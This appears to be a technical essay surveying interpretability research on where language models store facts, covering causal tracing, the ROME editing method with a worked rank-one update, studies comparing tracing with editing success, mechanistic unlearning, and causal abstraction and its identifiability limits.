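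The best reply to the Canada example is that facts learned in ordinary training often work in only one direction too. Models trained on "A is B" tend to fail when asked the reverse, a limitation called the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues attribute this partly to training on "A is B" building a route from A's tokens to B but not from B to A. A phone book sorted by name still stores the numbers, even though it is little help in finding out whose number you have. Likewise, a storage claim needs only a link from the subject to the object. Niu and colleagues' test shows that the link falls short of what philosophers call knowledge, a different and more demanding standard.

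Two other results give this reply modest support. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that strengthening a model's recall of facts improved its reasoning, so what the model recalls can be useful beyond a single phrase. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to build MLPs that hold chosen facts as keys and values without retraining. An MLP can therefore store facts, though a trained language model may use its MLPs differently.

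The toothache example is harder to answer, because a link that fails for a synonym looks like a link between words. But it tests what an editing method wrote into the weights, which may be narrower than what training put there. The grammar result doesn't have this weakness. If a search finds neurons for "these" as readily as neurons for capitals, finding a small group of neurons is not evidence that they store a fact. Saynova and colleagues' traces also support this conclusion, since the middle MLPs mattered for generic language modelling as well as exact recall.

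### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Some questions require two facts, so researchers can look for an intermediate step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

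Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore worked with a replacement model, using the method of a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network with 30 million features, to approximate the outputs of the original model's MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers label each one by looking at texts that activate it. For each prompt, the replacement model uses the original model's attention weights and adds error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

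The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature influences other features and the answer. They pruned the resulting attribution graph and simplified it by grouping related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route.

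All of this describes the replacement model, and the labels and groups are interpretations. Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model.

| Change inside Claude 3.5 Haiku | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Features that promote naming a capital weaken, but Texas features barely change |
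| Suppress the features that promote naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and substituted them for the Texas features. This result is the most persuasive, because the intervention changed only the supposed intermediate step and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce that change. Similar swaps with places that are not American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, and the researchers suggest that those features fit the circuit less naturally.

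Lindsey and colleagues also found parallel contributions. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one pathway led from features for Jordan to "basketball", and another led from the word "sport" to sports in general. This resembles Chughtai and colleagues' subject and relation heads, although the method was different and the model much more recent. Lindsey and colleagues report that several mechanisms worked in parallel in almost every prompt they investigated.

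The interventions also have weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which could create an off-distribution state. The method also guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, because it holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and effects on features before that layer therefore have to match the graph's predictions for direct effects. For this reason, the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

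"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are among the successes. Even in those cases, the graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas example is good evidence that this model can recall a fact in two steps, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

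The replacement model also leaves out much of what earlier researchers were trying to explain. It shows that features for Texas and "capital" promote "Austin", but Lindsey and colleagues note that it offers less detail about that single step of recall than other work does. Because it copies the attention weights, it cannot show why the last token attends to "Dallas" or whether the relation affects that attention. Geva and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues disagree about the relation's role, and settling this would require interventions on how attention heads compute their weights.

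## Testing a location by editing the weights

Causal tracing does not change the model's weights, so Meng and colleagues needed another experiment to test their storage claim. If a middle-layer MLP stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, editing its weights to replace Seattle with another city should make the model place the Space Needle in that city, however the question is worded. They tested this with ROME, their editing method.

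### Treating an MLP as a memory

ROME changes only W, the second of an MLP's two matrices. Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, which stores pairs of key and value vectors so that multiplying W by a key gives approximately the matching value. The key is the pattern of activity across all the MLP's neurons at the end of a subject's name, and the value is what the MLP adds to the hidden state. In Geva and colleagues' earlier account, each neuron had its own key and value.

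Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps.

1. Choose the key, k. Run the model on short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", record the neuron activations at the last subject token, and average them. The random openings make the key less dependent on one context. Without them, ROME's overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
2. Choose the value, v. Use gradient descent to find an output for this MLP, at the last subject token, that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark stays a landmark. This step does not touch the weights.
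3. Change W so that k produces v.

Many matrices would send k to v, and ROME picks the one that fits the existing keys and values best. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. (In practice, Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 samples of neuron activations on Wikipedia text.) They assume that W is already the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement W′k = v to the same problem gives W′C = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ, where L is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ, and therefore:

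W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and using W′k = v then gives L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the output the experimenter wants and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale. The change has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k.

For a small example, let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). Since Wk = k, the gap is (0.4, −0.8), and the denominator is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The new matrix W′ has the rows (1.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, 0.36). It maps k to (1, 0), as required, and leaves (0.8, −0.6) unchanged because that vector is at right angles to k. But it changes the output for keys that partly overlap with k, such as (1, 0), which W maps to (1, 0) and W′ maps to (1.24, −0.48). Editing a fact about the Space Needle can affect facts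 about a similar landmark in the same way.

The matrix C shifts this damage from common keys to rarer ones. If existing keys were often large in the first coordinate, so that C had a 4 in place of its first 1, the output for (1, 0) would change only about a third as much, while the output for (0, 1), a rarer direction, would change more.

The identity matrix in this example stores no facts, yet the edit works perfectly. The formula doesn't contain the old answer, so it could write "Paris" into a layer that had contributed nothing about Seattle. It also doesn't require W to be a well-fitted memory, because minimizing the change in outputs for existing keys gives the same formula. A successful edit therefore shows that the rest of the model responds to a new value supplied at that place, not that the layer stored the original fact.

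### Scores after an edit

Meng and colleagues tested ROME in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records, editing one fact at a time in the layer 18 MLP. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model finds the new object more probable than the old one on the edited prompt. The paraphrase score is the same percentage for rewordings of that prompt. The neighborhood score uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old object is still correct. It is the percentage of these prompts on which the model still finds the old object more probable than the new one.

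| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |

Fine-tuning here means training one MLP matrix on the new fact by gradient descent. It also changed many neighbouring facts unless it was limited, and then it often failed on rewordings. ROME avoided both problems and did about as well in GPT-J (99.9, 99.1 and 78.9).

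These scores only compare the probabilities of two objects. On the edited prompt, the new object's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's, but on rewordings the difference was only 62.7 points. The edit has a weaker effect when the wording changes, although the new object is usually still more probable than the old one.

Longer continuations show more of an edit's effects. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, combining the new fact with others learned in training. After another edit named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model's output described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this kind of change "essence drift".

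The results are good evidence that a single MLP can hold a new fact in a form the model can use. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads its edits over several MLP layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. But successfully inserting new facts is not direct evidence of where the model stored the facts it already had.

### Matching the average trace

Edits would be stronger evidence of where the original fact is stored if they worked best where the traces peak. Meng and colleagues tested this by running ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where they generalized best at layer 18, next to the layer 17 peak in the traces for MLP windows. Specificity also peaked in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation that the MLPs found by tracing store the facts.

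The match in tokens is fairly convincing, because targeting earlier or later tokens gave poor results. The match in layers is weaker evidence, because the best layer varies with the editing method even though the original facts were in the same place each time. Using 50 CounterFact records to find the best layer for fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues chose layer 1 of GPT-2 XL without a limit on the weights and layer 0 with one. In GPT-J they chose layers 21 and 0, respectively.

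The comparison also relies on averages. Suppose half the facts in a model have their strongest trace in layer 10 but are easiest to edit in layer 20, and the other half have their strongest trace in layer 20 but are easiest to edit in layer 10. The average curves would match, even though every fact was easiest to edit in a layer where its trace was weak. Only comparing traces and edits for individual facts can rule this out.

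### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made that comparison for 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact by restoring five MLP layers at a time, and for each layer they took the largest effect at any token, as a share of the lost probability. They set the noise at 0.094, nearly four times the 0.025 that Meng and colleagues give for GPT-J, so the two groups' traces may not be identical. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6, the default for this model, and at eight layers spread from the first to the last, the 28th.

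They measured edit success mainly by a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the false answer before the edit, and p′ is its probability afterwards. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, so it scores 0.75.

Facts with large tracing effects at layer 6 were no easier to edit there, although they should have been if tracing found the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Edits in layers 4 to 9, the usual range for GPT-J, also worked well for many facts whose strongest tracing effects were outside that range.

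Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could predict. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect by itself explained only 1.6%, so the increase is not small just because the choice of layer already captures what tracing reveals about which layers are good on average.

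The mismatch might have arisen because the tasks differ, since a trace restores a true answer and these edits insert a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tested five editing problems with each of four methods (ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers). The table shows the range of variance explained by the layer across the four methods, and the largest improvement from adding the tracing effect.

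| Problem | Goal of the edit | Explained by layer | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the corrupted run's answer likely | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer likelier | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
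| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely despite noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing resembles causal tracing most closely, because it has the same noisy input and the same target. Tracing also helps most with fact forcing, though even there an experimenter would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The small improvement for fact erasure is more surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help someone delete it.

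Hase and colleagues also considered whether most facts are spread so widely that any edit changes part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect still only raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset of questions, and with a trace that set clean MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

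### How much variation was left to explain

The 94.7% looks less impressive given that ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Editing the last layer has to fail for most prompts, because no later attention module can carry a change at the subject's name to the end of the prompt. These edits would fail no matter where the model stored its facts.

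A rough calculation shows that this one layer could produce almost all the variance in edit scores. The regression on edit layer has a typical error of 0.073, so the unexplained variance is 0.073², or about 0.0053. That is 5.3% of the total, which puts the total variance at about 0.10. If edits always scored 0 in one of eight layers and 0.97 in the other seven, the variance would be 0.97² × 1/8 × 7/8, which is also about 0.10. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest.

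At the layers where editing works, nearly every edit succeeds, so there is little variation for tracing or any other measure to predict. The correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 is weak evidence for the same reason. Hase and colleagues also tuned each method to keep its average rewrite score at or below 99%, and some of the small differences between facts may depend on that tuning.

The other measures are a fairer test because they have more room to vary. They resemble the three scores above but use changes in probability, and the overall score averages them. The last column divides what tracing adds by the variance that the layer leaves unexplained.

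| ROME in GPT-J | Layer alone | Layer and tracing | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7% | 94.8% | 2% |
| Paraphrase score | 27.9% | 30.3% | 3% |
| Neighborhood score | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall score | 62.0% | 62.9% | 2% |

For paraphrases, the layer leaves 72% of the variance unexplained, and the tracing effect still explains only about a thirtieth of that. At most layers, the tracing effect is somewhat negatively related to the overall score, so choosing layers with strong traces would not have helped. The ceiling on rewrite scores therefore weakens the paper's most quoted numbers but does not overturn its conclusion.

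Part of the remaining variation may be impossible to predict from any trace. A single fact's tracing effect also depends on the noise sample and, as Benz and colleagues found, on the wording of the prompt. An unreliable measurement correlates only weakly even with things it is related to. Tracing each fact twice with fresh noise and correlating the two results would show how strong the correlation with edit success could have been.

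### Later models and editing methods

Hase and colleagues tested no model larger than GPT-J, and they warn that larger models might behave differently. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B on five datasets with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They edited every fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best for the whole dataset.

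The single layer was nearly as good as the best layer per fact in most cases, scoring 0.987 against 1.000 on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where layers chosen by tracing did much worse than either.

| Rewrite accuracy on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best single layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
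| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The first row is an upper limit because each layer was chosen after the results were known. The second row also benefits from hindsight, but Datta and colleagues found that a good layer chosen on one set of facts generally worked on others. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of layer matters more than anything a trace shows about an individual fact.

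The results for token positions have held up better. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo used MEMIT to edit the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. In both models, edits worked best at the last subject token, remained strong at the first, and were much weaker at tokens after the subject. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, and the best layers overlapped with the traced ones without matching them exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

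Other researchers still rely on traces. *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing facts across different domains, selects the run of adjacent layers with the largest total indirect effect in each model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines the two approaches in Gemma-2-2B. It uses layers 3 to 10, where the gap between the effects of severing the MLPs and severing attention is largest, but it also compares edits in eight bands of layers on the same 1,000 CounterFact records. Comparing edits is a safer guide than tracing for anyone who only wants an edit to work.

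### Why edits succeed in so many layers

The lack of correlation between tracing effects and edit success could mean that tracing fails to find where a fact is stored, that an edit can succeed somewhere else, or both. Hase and colleagues describe a fact as stored where its tracing effect is large. This rules out the first explanation too early, since the weights that supply the fact may lie elsewhere.

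Hase et al. (2023) interpret their results to mean that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies where the hidden states carry information about a fact during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights will change the model's answer. On this reading, the two results can disagree without either being wrong, and a successful edit adds no support to a location found by tracing.

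This could happen because each layer adds its output to a running sum. Suppose several middle layers each add some evidence for "Seattle" at the end of "Space Needle". An edit in an earlier layer can add a vector for "Paris" that stays in the sum, and gradient descent can make that vector large enough to outweigh what the later layers add. An edit in a later layer can do the same, as long as attention still has information to copy from the name after that layer. Either edit can leave the weights that produce "Seattle" unchanged.

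Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because each layer needs suitable input from earlier ones. They cite Zhao and colleagues' work as evidence that rearranging layers badly damages a model, whereas Meng and colleagues had cited the same work as evidence that layers can change places with little effect. Both could be right if swapping neighbouring layers is mostly harmless but moving layers a long way is not.

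The idea is also close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If that is true, inserting a new fact at layer 18 should work whether the old one was in layer 14, in layer 20 or spread across ten layers. ROME's success then supports the conjecture about where facts could be stored, but it is weak evidence for where a particular fact was stored. Hase and colleagues' results extend the conjecture beyond the middle layers, because edits at layers 1 and 25 of 28 also had rewrite scores above 96%.

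### Edits at random locations

An edit should count as evidence for a location only if it works better there than the same kind of edit does elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) applied this test to a well-known result about truthfulness rather than factual recall. Li and colleagues had used probes rather than causal traces to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful.

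Wang and Veitch first compared these heads with 16 sets of 16 random heads, using the original type of edit. Editing the chosen heads worked far better, and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. This is weaker support for the location than it looks, because the same activations served both to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. A head on which probes were inaccurate would therefore also have received a poor edit.

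Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location by training a small change to the heads' output weights to favour true answers over false ones. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the same kind of change in every layer without restricting it to particular heads. It often worked just as well at the random heads. They also trained edits at 24 random single heads, and five matched the unrestricted training. None of the five had scored well with probes. If that proportion held for the whole model, about 200 heads would each match it.

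They conclude that the success of such an edit provides little or no evidence that the behaviour is located there. ROME's case is somewhat different, because a model may already have a tendency to answer truthfully in many places and need only a push to express it, whereas a ROME edit has to connect one name with one city without affecting other cities. Still, ROME's value is also found by optimization, and the layers that Hase and colleagues tested are the equivalent of the random heads, with edits succeeding at most of them.

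Wang and Veitch's experiment also shows why comparing layers can mislead, since a method that edits some layers poorly makes the others look special. The fine-tuning methods that did best at layers 0, 1 and 21 suggest that part of ROME's peak at layer 18 may likewise come from how ROME edits.

### Removing the old answer

All these tests measure whether a new answer appears. If a fact is stored in particular weights, changing those weights should also remove the old fact, so that the model can't recover it by another route. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. It compared causal tracing with choosing components based on the mechanism of recall, in which some MLPs look up a fact and later components extract it.

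For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose most quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probes, so there they used path patching. They first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components. In both cases they edited only these "lookup" MLPs. They changed the weights by gradient descent, and gave the lookup, tracing and random selections the same number of trainable parameters.

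In the main test, the researchers edited in a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes and checked whether the edit still held when the question format changed. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy on the new answer was over 40% higher than with the other selections. On CounterFact, the lookup edits also held up best on multiple-choice questions.

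Guo and colleagues next tested whether the edits had removed the old facts or only hidden them. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then asked them about the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so a model that had lost the facts should have gained little. After edits at the locations chosen by tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

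Probing gave similar results. In models edited at the traced locations, probes could read the original sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy, even though the models now gave the new one. This evidence is somewhat circular, because a rise in probe accuracy had also determined which layers counted as lookup layers, so editing those layers was bound to affect what probes could read. The multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this problem.

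Guo and colleagues present their results as a more nuanced alternative to the claim that localization doesn't help editing. But they agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing. Edits at traced locations often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. They suspect that methods that score components by their effect on the output favour components that extract the answer over components that supply it. When they used each method to select weights to switch off, the methods based on output effects did remove a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup MLPs.

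The advantage of the lookup MLPs varied by task and was small, for example, when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player at once. The retraining test was informative only for the edits to individual athletes, because on CounterFact the models recovered almost nothing whichever components had been edited. The best evidence that these MLPs hold facts therefore comes from a narrow set of facts with three possible answers, much like the set Nanda and colleagues had used when they extracted a working lookup from five MLP layers.

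An experimenter could apply the same test to Meng and colleagues' early site by editing a batch of unrelated facts in the traced MLPs at the last subject token, retraining the model on the true answers to half of them, and counting how many of the other true answers returned. Repeating this with the same number of MLPs from other layers would give the comparison that ROME's scores lack. If the true answers failed to return only after edits in the traced layers, that would be much better evidence of storage than being able to make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris.

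## Asking whether a rival explanation would pass the same tests

Guo and colleagues learned something from retraining their edited models because they could compare the results with those from editing other components in the same way. Any intervention needs such a comparison, because its result supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations made that result less likely. Suppose two explanations of the Space Needle trace seem equally likely, and under each there is a 90% chance that restoring the state at "le" will bring back "Seattle". If "Seattle" comes back, the two are still equally likely. If the chance had been only 10% under the second explanation, the first would now be nine times as likely as the second.

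Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several incompatible theories equally well. The severing test left one such case unresolved, because the middle MLPs might supply the fact or only complete the landmark's name. To find such cases systematically, researchers need explanations precise enough to predict the result of an intervention.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

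Causal abstraction is a formal standard for such explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, in which a rule computes each variable from others. The network has thousands of variables, while the explanation is an algorithm with only a few. One map, τ, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

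τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it takes on a different input. In a network, this means patching activations from one intact prompt into the run on another.

A hypothetical algorithm looks up its answer from two variables, L for the landmark and Q for whether the prompt asks for the city or the country. With the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum as landmarks, there are four prompts, whose answers are Paris, France, Rome and Italy. The base prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's city, and the source prompt asks for the Colosseum's country. If L takes its value from the source while Q keeps its value from the base, the algorithm returns "Rome", which is wrong for both prompts.

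To test whether a hidden state at the last token holds L, an experimenter can copy that state from the source run into the base run and check whether the network answers "Rome". Interchange accuracy is the share of all pairs of base and source prompts for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. Four prompts make 16 pairs, including the four that pair a prompt with itself.

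| What the copied state holds | Answer in the example | Matches out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The landmark only | Rome | 16 |
| Nothing that later layers use | Paris | 8 |
| The finished answer | Italy | 8 |

A state with no influence would also score 50%, so an accuracy of 50% doesn't mean that the explanation is half right.

The example also shows a limit of causal tracing. The clean and corrupted runs of a trace always share the same relation, and on the eight pairs with the same relation, a state that holds the finished answer always matches the algorithm. A trace of the late site therefore can't show whether a state holds the landmark or the answer, but swaps between prompts with different relations can. The state at the last subject token can't hold the finished answer, because the relation comes later in the sentence, but it might hold either the landmark's identity or a set of facts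 about it. Copying the state gives "Rome" in both cases, so even perfect interchange accuracy would not show what the middle MLPs contribute.

In the simplest form of causal abstraction, each variable corresponds to its own group of neurons, but trained networks are rarely organized this way. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs match, or both differ). The natural algorithm has one variable for each pair. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched these variables, but after rotating the space of hidden states, they could match each variable to a set of directions. DAS searches for such rotations. The choice of which maps to allow is therefore part of the explanation, and Geiger and colleagues leave open how broad the set of allowed maps should be.

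### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test can succeed even if the explanation leaves out parts of the network that matter. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, is stricter because it also tests what the explanation treats as irrelevant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a paper on the statistics of intervention experiments, describes causal scrubbing's interventions as resampling that should preserve the model's behaviour.

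The experimenter first states a hypothesis about which components matter and which features of the input each one responds to, then replaces all the activations together. A component that supposedly doesn't matter can take its value from any other prompt, and one that supposedly responds to only one feature can take its value from any prompt with the same feature. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do about as well as before.

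For the Space Needle, one hypothesis is that the middle MLPs at the last subject token matter only because they supply the city, and that attention in those layers doesn't matter at that token. To test this, an experimenter would replace the MLP outputs with those from another Seattle landmark and the attention outputs with those from an unrelated subject. If "Seattle" became much less likely, the hypothesis would be wrong or incomplete. Meng and colleagues' restorations can't test this, because they never replace the supposedly unimportant states in a working model.

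Passing the test would still not prove the hypothesis. Even if the MLPs only complete the name, the model could still answer "Seattle" after the replacements, because later layers could treat the subject as the other landmark, which is also in Seattle. A vague hypothesis also passes too easily. If someone claims that every component responds to every detail of the prompt, there is nothing to replace, so the model's behaviour can't change.

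### Counting the explanations that pass

Researchers can list every possible explanation of a very small network, but not of a large language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

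In the first search, they ran every possible circuit (a part of the network) by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables with an interchange accuracy of 100%. The table gives the counts for one network with three neurons in each hidden layer.

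| Explanations that passed | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR by themselves | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test could not determine which one the network used or where.

Some of these rivals differ very little. For another network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of a single circuit. In the first, the output reverses the value of one neuron in the second hidden layer. In the second, the output also depends on that neuron's neighbour. Working through the gates shows that these two readings disagree only when both neurons are 0, which none of the four possible inputs produces. Running the network normally therefore can't distinguish them, and forcing both neurons to 0 would create an off-distribution state. The totals count such similar readings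 as separate explanations, so they overstate how many substantially different explanations the network allows.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates.

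It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Two binary inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source, so an explanation has few tests to pass. An explanation of a language model can be tested on millions of pairs, but the model also has far more places where an algorithm might fit. Méloux and colleagues used somewhat more realistic data when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that passed.

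They also question whether a unique explanation is always necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may likewise accept several explanations that work equally well. But someone who claims that a fact is stored in one place and not in another can't also accept an explanation that puts it elsewhere.

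### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The matches in these small networks were between variables and groups of neurons. A more flexible map makes the problem worse. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system implements any computation if one may choose freely how to translate its states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for neural networks. They allow any reversible map of each layer's states, and they make five assumptions:

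1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own group.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions only use values that some input produces. The second and third assumptions show roughly why. Each hidden state identifies the input it came from, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and map to a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The match is perfect, but it depends on the map computing the algorithm's answer.

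The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that don't. They trained maps between Pythia models and an algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy was near-perfect even in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

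But a perfect map can be hard to find. In a smaller network, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their non-linear map being too small.

The natural reply is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly tracked the model's own performance. This restriction restores much of the test's content, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linearly encoded variable in a pretrained large language model, but there are examples in small recurrent networks. Preferring simple maps raises a similar difficulty, because nobody has a principled way to decide how much added accuracy justifies an extra layer of complexity. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity was not enough to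 identify a single explanation, even in their tiny networks.

Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that captures how the model handles names in general should also work on names it wasn't trained on.

Causal tracing doesn't train a map, so it avoids this problem. Rival explanations of its results come from the choice of what to corrupt and from the fact that many states can carry the same information. The theorem is more relevant to attempts to interpret a traced state, especially those that rely on a flexible trained map.

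*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first finding one. This could help with the comparison between GPT-2 XL and Qwen, though two models can share an interpretation that nobody has identified correctly.

### Untrained networks and other baselines

Sutter and colleagues' random models are a useful control for any method. An untrained network has learned no facts, so whatever the method finds there must come from the architecture, the inputs or the method itself. Vig and colleagues' analysis of gender bias passed this check because it found almost no total effect in an untrained GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues' search still found a working direction after they replaced an MLP's weights with random ones, so it failed the check.

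Meng and colleagues do not report running causal tracing on an untrained model. This test would need a different measure, because an untrained GPT-2 XL would not favour "Seattle" over other words. An experimenter could, for example, measure how far each restoration moves the full set of output probabilities back towards the clean run. If the same early site appeared, the architecture alone would be enough to produce it. The site seems unlikely to appear, because attention in an untrained model is spread fairly evenly and should give no special weight to the end of a name.

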